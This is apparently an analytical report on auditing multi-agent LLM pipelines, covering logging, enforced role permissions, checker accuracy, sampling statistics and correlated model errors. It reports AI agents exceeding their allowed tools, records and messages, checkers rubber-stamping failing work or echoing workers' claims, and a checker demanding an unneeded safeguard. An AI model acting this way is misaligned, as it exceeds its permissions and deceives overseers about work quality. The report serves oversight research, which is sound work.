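The third set of experiments tests what an auditor can still learn when the logs are gone. The method uses a secret key for each agent to slightly adjust the model's choice of words as it writes, so that someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harsher test without any agent identifiers, correct attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods managed at most 4.2%. The operator has to install the method before the run. It recovers the authorship and order of passages in the final text, but it cannot show who instructed whom, whether anyone followed a rule, or whether a record is genuine. Nian and colleagues therefore say it is no substitute for logging.

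They built all three tools themselves, tested only open-source systems and have not yet fully audited a deployed system. They have shown that writing good records adds little overhead, but they have not tested whether an outsider could reach a sound verdict from those records. As a first step they propose an "Auditability Card", on which a developer answers one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. On the sample card for Aegis, the sixth answer is that Aegis has no built-in recovery.

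### Legal duties

Some systems are legally required to keep records. Seck notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs so that they can be monitored once they are on the market. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Outside the EU, Seck points to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and requires them to document the clinical reasoning behind a diagnosis or treatment. Seck concludes from such rules that an explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred, and that a summary written afterwards is not enough. This is the interpretation of an independent researcher, who does not claim that the design is legally sufficient. If it is right, a coordinator's sign-off file would not meet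 the standard by itself.

But a fuller record also holds more personal data, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive logs can conflict with the EU's data protection rules, which require organisations to keep no more such data than they need. In the trial job, a log with the full text of every page a worker opened might include details about individual patients. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which only someone with the key can match to the originals, and keeping the full texts in a separate, encrypted store with restricted access. An auditor would then need permission to open that store before she could read brief 3.

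## What changes when role boundaries are enforced and not merely requested?

In the trial job, an auditor could tell from the permissions alone that worker 3 wrote `rows-03.csv`. This would not have been possible if the limits had been stated only in the prompts, because a checker whose prompt forbids editing can still edit if the harness gives it an editing tool.

A harness can enforce a role in several ways. It can withhold a tool, as Roo Code did when it gave its coordinator no means of reading or writing files. Withholding an editing tool is not enough if the instance can run shell commands, because those can also overwrite files. File permissions put the limit on the file itself. A container, an isolated environment with its own file system, is stricter still. If the harness leaves a folder out of the checker's container, no command run there can reach it. The harness can also give each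 instance its own conversation history, which restricts what the instance reads.

Two runs can share the same role descriptions but differ in whether the role boundaries are enforced. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that divides checking among six roles and runs on either of two harnesses. One harness enforces limits on the tools each instance can use. The other, which the experiments used, states those limits in the prompt, though in one mode the roles that gather evidence also work in an isolated environment. The paper calls this difference "a known fidelity gap". An auditor with only the role descriptions would not know about it.

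### A benchmark with three locked roles

To measure what enforcement does, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, built a set of programming and data tasks for a team of three instances. They call the roles Planner, Executor and Verifier, which correspond to a planner, a worker and a checker. Each runs in its own container with these permissions:

| | Planner | Worker | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
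| Full specification | read | none | read |
| Short brief | read | read | none |
| Folder with the work | none | read and write | read |
| Worker's test logs | none | read and write | read |
| Verdict file | none | none | write |
| Running commands | no | yes | no |

All three roles can message one another. No single role can read the full specification, change the work and also certify the result, so a run can succeed only if the roles share information.

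The benchmark has 851 task templates. Kim and colleagues adapted 650 of them from bug reports on open-source projects such as Django and NumPy, wrote 161 themselves, and took the other 40 from public datasets and accounts of real system failures. A generator turns each template into a set of files, varying details such as configuration values and the location of the bug, producing 931 instances. In the 161 tasks they wrote themselves, the critical constraints appear only in the full specification. The worker cannot find them in its brief or the code, so it depends on the planner's messages.

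A script grades the finished files by running a fixed list of checks, with no model involved. The score is the share of checks satisfied, and the same files always get the same score. A submission passes only if it satisfies every check. The agents cannot see the expected outputs. The script can be used to judge the checker as well as the worker, because the checker's verdict can be compared with a result that no instance influenced.

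Each task can run under five conditions:

| Condition | Instances | Who reads the full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | One, with every permission | That instance |
| Restricted | One, with the worker's permissions | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner, worker, checker | Planner and checker |
| No planner | Worker, checker | Checker |
| No checker | Planner, worker | Planner |

The gap between the solo and restricted conditions shows how much it costs to lose the specification. Kim and colleagues measure how much of that gap a team recovers:

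$$\text{TNI} = \frac{S_{\text{team}} - S_{\text{restricted}}}{\max(0.05,\; S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{restricted}})}$$

Here $S$ is the average score under a condition, and TNI stands for Teamwork Necessity Index. A value of 1 means that three instances passing messages did as well as one instance that could see everything. In one task, a project in three programming languages fails to build because the languages expect different file layouts, and only the specification gives the correct one. The restricted agent guessed wrong and scored 0.10. The solo agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. The full team scored 1.00, after its checker rejected two attempts that broke the build. By the formula, the index is 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6, although the paper gives 2.00.

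### The same team with and without locks

The comparison most relevant to enforcement had 150 planned runs per condition (25 tasks, two versions of each, and models from three vendors). In the prompt-only condition, the three roles shared tools and a message history, and only the prompts defined each role's job. In the enforced condition, each role had its own environment and message history.

| | Prompt only | Enforced |
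|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Runs that passed every check | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Turns that broke a role rule, average per run | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Attempts by the checker to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Events in which the worker did the planning | 261 | 416 |

Kim and colleagues paired runs of the same task and model and compared pass rates with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one run passed and the other failed. The adjusted p-value was 0.907, so a gap as large as 2.2 points would not be unusual if enforcement had no effect. But the confidence interval for each rate is about 15 or 16 points wide, and the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

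Under enforcement, the checker's attempts to edit fell by a factor of 3.6, to 72. Those attempts also had less effect, because the harness returns an error message, whereas a prompt-only checker has the tools to carry out its edits. However, one run can contribute many attempts, so the drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The planned test of role compliance, which compared whole runs, showed no significant difference (adjusted p = 0.113).

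The average share of turns that broke a rule also hardly changed, because workers did more of the planning. The two kinds of event totaled 517 without enforcement and 488 with it, so the locks seem to have changed the type of violation more than the amount. Workers probably planned more because, without the specification, they had to work out for themselves what the task required. A harness can block reading, writing and running commands, but file permissions can't prevent a worker from planning, because it can plan in text without using a tool.

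The study also changed two things at once, because the prompt-only roles shared both a history and an environment. A third condition, with separate environments and a shared history, was meant to separate their effects. It lost 48 of its 150 runs when a usage quota for one model ran out, which is also why only 400 of the 450 planned runs were valid. Its pass rate was 48.0% on the remaining runs and 32.7% if the missing runs count as failures, so the result is inconclusive.

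On these results, someone who only wants working code has little reason to prefer enforced roles, but an auditor has more. Suppose that checker-1 in the trial job had found a wrong patient count in row 112, corrected it, and reported that all five rows it had checked in batch 3 were correct. The table would have had one fewer error, but the verdict file would have reported no errors in a sample that contained one, and the group would have underestimated the errors among the 45 rows that nobody checked. The corrected count would also have come from an instance other than its recorded author, and no other instance would have reviewed it.

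When role boundaries are set only in prompts, an auditor has to search the full trace to rule out edits by the checker. If the system enforces those boundaries, she can rule out such edits by looking at the checker's permissions, provided that the run record includes the permissions in force and not just the role descriptions.

These tasks may also understate the benefit of enforcement, because nobody was trying to break the boundaries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compared two versions of a system that differed only in whether they ran inside an operating-system sandbox. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.7% with it.

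### What an approval was worth

Keeping the checker away from the code protects its independence but not its judgment. Kim and colleagues measured the judgment in a larger set of 2,025 runs, all with enforced roles, in which small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took the three roles in every combination. The checker delivered a verdict in 1,083 of them:

| | Checker approved | Checker rejected |
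|---|---|---|
| Work passed the grader | 285 | 20 |
| Work failed the grader | 384 | 394 |

The false acceptance rate was 49.4% (384 of 778). It ranged from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini-3 Flash, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 60%. The false rejection rate was 6.6%.

An auditor reading the verdicts afterwards needs to know how often each kind of verdict was right. Of the 669 approved submissions, 285 (43%) had passed the grader, compared with 28% of all submissions that received a verdict. Approved submissions were therefore more likely to have passed than submissions overall, but most had still failed. Rejections were right 95% of the time. These shares depend on how hard the tasks are, and approvals would be more reliable on easier work. Even so, a checker that approves half of all failing work weakens any estimate of quality based on a sample of its verdicts.

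The other 942 runs ended without a valid verdict because of harness errors, time limits or a checker that had not finished. Counting them as rejections of failing work lowers the false acceptance rate to 384 out of 1,720, or 22.3%. That is the better estimate for a pipeline that treats a missing verdict as a rejection, although some of the 942 submissions may have been good. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* builds this rule into the software by returning a value other than yes or no when a check crashes, so that no part of the program can treat the result as a pass. For a group that needs a verdict on every item, the relevant figure is 66.5%, the share of the 2,025 runs in which the verdict was wrong or missing.

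Some of the apparent false acceptances could be grader errors. To test this, Kim and colleagues selected 57 tasks where they had a solution that the grader accepted and the models' results differed. Where possible, they also broke working code and confirmed that the grader rejected it. The false acceptance rate on these tasks was 38.7%, so faulty grading may account for part of the 49.4% but probably not most of it.

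Three patterns recurred in the 384 cases. Some checkers approved the work without opening the evidence, which was most common with Haiku. Others repeated the worker's claim that it had finished, most often with Gemini-3 Flash. The rest tried to edit the code instead of judging it. The prompt told the checker to check every requirement and approve only if all were satisfied, but checkers could ignore this instruction just as they could ignore one not to edit.

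A prompt can also bias a checker toward approval. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tells its plan checker to approve by default, to offset models' tendency to find too many faults when they correct themselves. "Approved" in that system's log means that the checker noticed no specific defect that a different plan would fix, so an auditor needs to see the checker's prompt as well as its verdict.

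The permissions probably contributed to the false acceptances, because TeamBench's checker cannot run commands and has to rely on test logs that the worker produced. A harness could still enforce the boundary while giving the checker its own copy of the work, where it could run tests without being able to change the original. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, a dedicated role runs the checks and stores the evidence.

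A side experiment shows why separate histories matter for checking. Kim and colleagues had three models judge 285 submissions, first with the grader's verdict visible and then without it. Agreement among the judges, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.74 with the verdict visible and 0.07 without it. The judges had mostly been agreeing with the grader's answer. If several checkers in a pipeline can read the first one's verdict, their agreement may likewise be weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

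### Did the extra roles improve the work?

In a test of 155 tasks, Kim and colleagues report that removing the checker raised the average score by 5.5 points. A checker without write access can still do damage through its feedback. In one task, based on a bug in Django, the team without a checker scored 0.33 and the full team scored 0.25. The checker had read a patch that would have improved the score and asked for an unnecessary safeguard. The worker overcorrected in response and broke a test that had passed. They partly attribute such losses to edits by the checker, but the permissions should have blocked those edits, so rework prompted by the checker's feedback seems the better explanation.

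The 5.5 points come from a single model, Gemini-3 Flash, which was also the most lenient checker of the three. The benchmark's leaderboard, which covers 13 models on 90 tasks, gives a more mixed picture. Seven models passed more tasks with a checker than without one, five passed fewer and one passed the same number. The table gives pass rates in per cent for five of the models, each filling every role:

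| Model | Solo | Full team | No checker | No planner | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 27.8 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 28.9 | 1.1 | 18.9 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 14.4 | 18.9 |

For Sonnet and Haiku, removing the checker eliminated nearly all of the team's results, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that checkers do harm.

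The solo scores are also strange. Kim and colleagues cite Sonnet's gain of 20 points over its solo score as evidence that teams help models that do poorly alone. But Sonnet did exactly as well alone without the specification as the full team did with it, and GPT-5.4 did better. Access to the requirements should not lower an agent's score by 20 points. Something other than a lack of teammates must have held these models back in the solo condition. Until someone finds out what it was, comparisons between team and solo scores on the leaderboard deserve little weight.

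The finding that teams help on hard tasks and hurt on easy ones calls for the same caution, for a different reason. In the 155-task test, the full team beat the solo agent by only 0.5 points on average, which is not a significant difference. Kim and colleagues then sorted the tasks into five equal groups by solo score. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent in the group where the solo agent had done worst, 8.8 points higher in the next group, and between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower in the other three. The researchers tested three explanations, including the idea that the planner simply adds a second round of reasoning, and the data supported none of them.

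Part of the pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Suppose a solo agent and a team both average 0.5 on a task over many attempts, but the solo agent scores 0.1 in the recorded run. The task goes into the hardest group, and the team, scoring its usual 0.5, seems to have gained 40 points. Likewise, a lucky solo run puts a task into the easiest group and makes the team look harmful. This effect, called regression to the mean, could be substantial here because 28.9% of results in the mixed-vendor test flipped between pass and fail when the same combination repeated a task. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of solo runs would remove the problem. The underlying claim is still plausible, because a team has little room to improve on a solo agent that already satisfies 90% of the checks, and it could break many of the checks that pass.

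The planner added only 2.4 points, mostly on hard tasks whose specification contained rules that the worker could not infer. Much of the planner's information seems not to have reached the work. Kim and colleagues listed the critical terms, such as required names and values, in the specifications of 15 tasks. Over 792 runs, the planner's messages contained 79% of these terms on average, but the worker's commands and their results contained only 24%. The trial job lost the word "randomised" in the same way. The 24% is a lower bound on how much information reached the work, because a worker can follow an instruction without repeating its wording. Still, the gap suggests that most of the loss occurs after the message arrives, so a more thorough brief would not help.

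In the 2,025 runs with mixed vendors, the choice of worker and checker affected the pass rate more than the choice of planner. The best combination, with a planner from Google and a worker and checker from Anthropic, passed 26.7% of its runs for $20.52. An all-Anthropic team passed 22.7% for $39.58. The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in pass rate, because each team had only 75 runs (20 passes against 17) and the ranking of combinations changed almost completely from one repetition to the next.

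### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also asked 18 people to do some of the tasks in 40 sessions. One person worked alone in 12 sessions, one person acted as checker for an AI planner and an AI worker in 17, and three people took the three roles in 11, with the same file access as the agents.

| | One person | Person checking two agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
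| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Sessions that ended in approval | no verdict recorded | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Average score from the grader | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

People who checked the agents' work typically approved it within minutes, but only 4 of those 17 submissions met the grader's full standard. None of the 11 submissions from the human teams met it, although some may have deserved to pass because the grading of these sessions could not fully reproduce one of the tests.

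Participants in the human teams rated the checker's role highly and named missed verification as a main cause of failure in only 4 of 32 questionnaires. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the poor record of the AI checkers and suggest that the role is sound but that models perform it badly. However, the human checkers accepted every submission they saw, and people who overlook a fault are unlikely to report it in a questionnaire afterwards. The study had too few sessions, and the human teams had mostly hard tasks, so it cannot show whether people or models check better. It does give a reason to doubt that using a human checker fixes false acceptance, at least when that person is given a finished product and an approve button.

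The second most common complaint, after time pressure, was that another role held information the person needed. It came up in 14 of the 32 questionnaires.

### How far TeamBench resembles a pipeline with a coordinator

TeamBench has no full coordinator. Its planner explains the task but doesn't write the worker's brief (the benchmark supplies it), order checks, or decide what to do about a verdict. The coordinator in the trial job did all of these things. It also accepted the nine batches it had not sent back, a kind of approval that TeamBench gives to the checker. The enforcement results therefore apply most directly to the boundary between worker and checker. They don't show what happens when the instance that planned the work also decides whether the checks were sufficient.

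The protocol is also narrow, since the agents have a limited number of turns and exchange only files and short messages. A longer exchange might recover some of the lost specification, or it might give the worker more chances to persuade the checker to approve. The 49.4% comes from models that were small even by the standards of the time, and vendors have since released stronger ones, so a current checker may do much better. The case for checking permissions in a given pipeline depends less on the model, because a folder missing from a container is unavailable to any model running there.

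### Boundaries that a harness records but does not block

TeamBench counts violations of three roles in mostly technical work. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of jobs, with 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare, law and office administration. A typical task has four or five roles, one of which coordinates the others. Each role has rules on which tools it needs, which it has no use for and which it must not use, as well as which records it may open and what information it may receive. For example, a coordinator may have to leave private records to a specialist.

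The agents see their goal, role prompts and tools, but not the rules that set their boundaries. The harness lets them act and logs every tool call and message. After the run, a program compares the log with the rules. The method measures what agents do when a boundary is written down but not enforced.

Each kind of boundary gets a score that starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for a minor violation and 0.30 for a serious one, down to a minimum of 0. An agent team that twice used a forbidden tool and once used an unnecessary one would score 0.25 for tools. The averages were:

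| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Access to records and other resources | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Content of messages between agents | – | 0.58 |
| Recipients of messages | – | 0.84 |

In every harness that Liu and colleagues tested, more than half of the agents in an average task broke at least one rule. Agents that coordinated others, handled important records or carried out the final action were more likely to break a rule.

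They conclude that using several agents amplifies violations. The scores support that conclusion but overstate the effect. Teams take more actions, and the score subtracts a penalty for every violation without dividing by the number of actions, so a longer run scores worse even if each action is equally safe. Teams also have more boundaries to cross. A coordinator commits a violation by opening a client's file that only the specialist should open, while a single agent doing the whole job would be reading a file it needs. Some of the extra violations exist only because someone divided the work. They still matter to an auditor, because the division was supposed to guarantee that certain instances never saw certain data.

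A harness could prevent many of these violations. It can check names and identifiers to decide whether a role may call a tool or open a particular record, so the program that Liu and colleagues run after the fact could in principle run before each action and block those that break the rules. Messages are harder to control because agents mostly wrote to permitted recipients but included information that those recipients should not have had. A rule about who may write to whom would not catch this, and a content filter would have to recognise sensitive information in free text.

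Nobody could detect these boundary violations from the finished work. On the open-source harness OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on task completion (0.74 against 0.56) but lower on keeping within the boundaries (an average of 0.34 against 0.77). A customer who saw only the results would have preferred Claude.

### Agents with no channel to one another

One way to stop agents from leaking information to each other is to give them no means of communicating. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, designs a system on this principle, called Agentic Redux, and defines an agent for a role $r$ as a function:

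$$\alpha_r : \mathrm{Slice}(r) \times \Omega \to \mathrm{Action}(r)$$

The agent has two inputs. Its slice is the part of the system's data that the role needs, and $\Omega$ consists of the replies it gets from outside sources such as a language model. The agent outputs a proposed action and cannot change any data itself. The definition has no input for messages from other agents.

Proposals go to a "meta-agent", which despite its name is an ordinary program with a list of rules that must always hold. For each proposal it does the following:

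1. It computes what the data would look like after the action.
2. It tests that result against each rule in order.
3. If a rule fails, it leaves the data unchanged, and either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person.
4. If every rule holds, it makes the change.
5. In each case, it adds exactly one entry to the log, with the time, the proposed action, the decision and any rule that failed.

Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each proposal is within budget on its own, and neither agent has information about the other. If both could act directly, they would overspend by $5,000. The meta-agent reviews the proposals one at a time, approves whichever comes first and rejects the other.

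Sterling developed the design for a real problem of this kind, billing for drug tests in Arizona. A patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days is entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days, but after a relapse to only one every 7 days. Suppose the patient has a detailed test on 23 March, and a quick test detects opioids on 26 March. A second detailed test that day is not covered, because the quick test result puts the patient under the 7-day limit. A billing agent whose data still showed 90 days of abstinence would approve the claim. Isolating the agents creates this risk, and the design relies on a central program with access to all the data to prevent such errors.

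Sterling proves that if the data satisfy the rules at the start, they satisfy them after every change, whatever the agents propose, even if a proposal results from hallucination or a deliberate attack. Sterling also proves that every decision produces one log entry and that the system never alters an entry. Because each approved action changes the data in a fixed way, an auditor can start from the initial data, replay the approved actions in order and reconstruct every later state without relying on anyone's summary, which most logs do not allow.

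The proofs cover only what the software does. An operator can still edit the log file afterwards, and guarding against that requires hashes or signatures held elsewhere. The proofs also assume that the program contains no bugs, and Sterling advises adding a separate layer that watches for the behaviour the design rules out. The isolation is also incomplete. If two roles share a field, one agent can learn what another did once the change has gone through, and if that field holds free text, agents can use it to send each other messages.

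The rules can refer only to recorded data, which is a more serious limitation for work like the trial job. The group could require that no row enter the table without approval from an instance that did not write it. The meta-agent would enforce this without exception, but it could not check whether the approval was correct. All 384 false acceptances in TeamBench would have satisfied that rule.

When the meta-agent refers a decision to a human supervisor, whom Sterling calls the counselor, work stops until that person decides. The decision may break the rules as long as it is logged in the standard format, so the guarantee then holds only if the supervisor's changes follow the rules. Sterling offers proofs and working code for two applications but no measurements of how well the agents perform. Sterling also reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs,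 and reports finding errors in earlier versions of some of them.

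## How many errors can spot checks catch?

Locked permissions stop a checker from rewriting the work, but they do nothing for the rows it never opens. In the trial job, the first checker read 50 rows out of 500. Suppose that ten of the 500 are bad and that the 50 are a random draw. For $N$ outputs, $D$ of them bad, a sample of $n$ and a checker that never errs, the chance of catching at least one bad output is

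$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible samples of size $n$, and the numerator is the number of those samples that contain no bad rows. For the trial job, the fraction is $\frac{450}{500} \times \frac{449}{499} \times \dots \times \frac{441}{491}$, with one factor for each bad row that must fall outside the sample. The product is 0.345, so the check finds at least one bad row about 65% of the time.

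Real checkers miss things. Let $s$ be the probability that a checker rejects a bad row when it reads one. Each bad row is in the sample with probability $n/N$, so it escapes with probability $1 - sn/N$. If the rows escape independently of one another, then

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{sn}{N}\right)^{D}$$

In TeamBench, Kim and colleagues found that checkers accepted 49.4% of bad work, which makes $s$ 0.506 and lowers the 65% to about 41%. A checker in the trial job should do better, because comparing one figure with one page is easier than judging a whole programming task, as the TeamBench checkers did.

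A spot check that catches at least one bad row will usually miss most of the ten. The sample contains one of them on average, and the weaker checker rejects half of the bad rows it sees, so it catches about one in twenty of all bad rows. If workers repair only the errors found in the sample, the table's error rate falls from 2% to 1.8% with the perfect checker and to 1.9% with the weaker one. Spot checks therefore remove few errors, but they help the group decide whether to accept the table and where to look further.

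False alarms complicate that decision. TeamBench's checkers also rejected 6.6% of good work. At that rate, a sample with 49 good rows and one bad row would produce, on average, about 3.2 false rejections and 0.5 correct ones. The apparent error rate would be over 7%, although the true rate was 2%. The trial job therefore requires the checker to return the page that supports each verdict, so that someone can confirm a rejection before ordering repairs.

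To raise the chance of catching at least one error to 95%, a perfect checker would need to review 129 rows, and the weaker one about 256. A single disastrous row is much harder to find, and a sample of 50 rows misses it nine times in ten.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the checker reads 50 rows and finds nothing wrong. The usual upper bound on the error rate is the rate $p$ at which a sample of $n$ rows would still contain no errors 5% of the time, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3, $p$ is close to $3/n$, or about 6% for 50 rows. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

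If all 50 checked rows pass, the upper bound on the error rate is 6%. For a table of 500 rows, an exact calculation gives a bound of 27 bad rows, or 5.4%. The group in the trial job tolerates 3%, so checking 50 rows could not have shown that the table met this limit, even if every row had passed. The group would have needed to check 85 rows without finding a failure. With the weaker checker, 50 passing rows count as about 25, and the bound rises to roughly 12%.

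The PCAOB, which regulates company audits in the US, uses similar numbers in an example in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor who tolerates a 5% deviation rate and finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. Two or more deviations would make that risk unacceptably high. By that standard, the coordinator accepted the other nine batches too quickly. One failure in 45 is 2.2%, which is under the 5% limit, but the same result is compatible with as many as 43 bad rows among the 450, or nearly 10%.

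Manufacturers face the same problem when a shipment of parts arrives. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample and accepts the whole lot if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in the statistics handbook of the American standards institute NIST, stresses that the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot rather than to estimate its quality.

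A plan of this kind can separate good lots from very bad ones with fairly few inspections, but it is less reliable for lots in between. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online statistics text, works out a plan for a lot of 500, the size of the trial table. The buyer inspects 51 items and accepts the lot if no more than five are defective. A lot with 5% defects passes about 96% of the time, and a lot with 15% defects still passes about 20% of the time. For a lot with 8% defects to pass only 20% of the time, the buyer has to inspect 226 items.

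Taking the sample in two stages saves some of this work. For a lot of 1,000, the chapter replaces one sample of 134 with a first sample of 88. The buyer accepts the lot if that sample has at most one defect, rejects it if there are four or more, and draws another 88 if there are two or three. The chance of accepting a lot with 5% defects stays just under 8%. Two-stage plans are awkward when a laboratory test takes days, but an agent pipeline can check a second sample in minutes.

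### Where to spend fifty checks

The trial job drew five rows from each of the ten workers instead of 50 from the whole table. If each worker has produced one bad row, this makes almost no difference to the chance of a catch. If all ten bad rows come from one worker, five checks find at least one of them with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{40}{5}}{\binom{50}{5}} \approx 69\%$$

The larger benefit comes after a spot check fails, when the checker can read the other 45 rows in that batch. The table assumes that the checker always reads them and that the weaker checker's misses are independent.

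| | One bad row per worker | All ten from one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker: chance of at least one catch | 65% | 69% |
| Perfect checker: bad rows found on average, follow-up included | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Weaker checker: chance of at least one catch | 41% | 42% |
| Weaker checker: bad rows found on average, follow-up included | 0.5 | 2.3 |

*Attribute Sampling Plans* describes this procedure as rectification sampling, in which a failed sample triggers inspection of the rest of the lot. It works well when errors in a batch share a cause, such as a garbled brief, but adds little when each worker makes an occasional slip. In the trial job, a new worker redid all of batch 3 rather than only inspecting it, so correcting the errors didn't depend on the checker recognising each bad row.

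A third option is to concentrate the checks on rows that look risky. Suppose a program flags 100 rows, for example because the report gives two different patient counts, and the checker reads 40 of those and 10 of the other 400. If the flagged rows include seven of the ten bad ones, the chance of catching at least one bad row rises to 98%, and the checker finds nearly three on average. If the flagged rows include none of them, the chance falls to 23%.

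Disagreement between models is one possible flag. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests this by measuring the probability that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. In six pairings of small models from different families, a measure based on the second model's uncertainty scored between 0.63 and 0.88. The first model's own uncertainty did better in three of the six. The second model helped in the pairings where it was at least 21 points more accurate than the first.

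The raw failure rate from a risk-weighted sample also can't be applied directly to the whole table. If three of the 40 flagged rows fail and none of the other ten do, the raw rate is 6%, which overstates the problem because the checker deliberately sampled more of the flagged rows. PCAOB tells auditors to project each group separately and add the results. Here that gives 7.5 bad rows among the flagged 100 and none among the rest, or 1.5% of the table. PCAOB also tells auditors to examine every item whose error alone could exceed the amount they can tolerate, instead of leaving its selection to chance.

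Sampling rows cannot reveal a missing row. The PCAOB notes that an auditor likewise cannot find unrecorded debts by sampling the recorded ones. To catch missing rows in the trial job, checkers would have to sample from the list of reports instead. They may well overlook gaps within a row too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted contradictions, fabrications and omissions in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest to detect for human readers and for every model tested.

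### The auditors' risk model

Auditors treat a sample as one barrier among several:

$$AR = IR \times CR \times DR$$

Audit risk ($AR$) is the chance that a serious error occurs and goes undetected. Inherent risk ($IR$) is the chance that the error occurs, control risk ($CR$) is the chance that the organisation's own controls miss it, and detection risk ($DR$) is the chance that the auditor also misses it.

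Suppose a serious error in the trial job is a table with 16 bad rows, just over the 3% limit. The group thinks there is a 50% chance that the workers produce such a table, and a 60% chance that the receipts and format checks fail to expose it. A random sample of 50 rows has an 18% chance of containing none of the 16 bad rows. If any failure leads to a full investigation, audit risk is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.18$, or about 5%. With the weaker checker, detection risk rises from 18% to 44%, and audit risk rises to 13%.

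The PCAOB's version divides detection risk into two factors, one for the sample and one for other tests, such as checking whether the figures as a whole are plausible. In its worked example, an auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. Inherent risk is at its maximum of 1, controls would miss half of all serious errors, and the other tests would miss 30%. The sample's detection risk can then be as high as $0.05/(1 \times 0.5 \times 0.3)$, or 33%. Good automatic checks can therefore justify a smaller sample.

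PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, which comes from not looking at everything, from nonsampling risk, which includes failing to recognise an error in a document the auditor has read. For the formula, it treats nonsampling risk as negligible on the grounds that audit firms train and supervise their staff. This assumption matters a great deal for model checkers, because a checker that accepts half of all bad work has a large nonsampling risk. Reading more rows reduces that risk only if the checker's misses are independent.

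Each factor is also conditional on the failure of the earlier barriers. If the program, the worker and the checker all miss the same kind of fault, detection risk for that fault is close to 100%, and audit risk in the example rises to 30%.

### Copies of a model repeat its mistakes

An average detection rate of 50.6% could arise in two ways. The checker might catch any bad row about half the time, in which case reading all 500 rows would expose at least one of the ten bad ones 99.9% of the time. Or it might always catch about half of all kinds of error and never catch the others. If all ten bad rows share one kind of error, reading the whole table would then expose at least one of them only 51% of the time. For example, if worker 3 and its checker both treat "number of patients" as patients analysed, checking more rows only produces more wrong approvals.

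The broadest evidence on shared mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Counting only errors matters because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

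| | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 7 points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies, so the problem may grow as models improve. Models sold under different brands may also be the same model. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though neither company had announced a connection. Some of the general overlap probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone.

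Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Weaker models in the vote may explain some of that shortfall. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. Some of that correlation is not due to similarities between the models, because a surprising outcome makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

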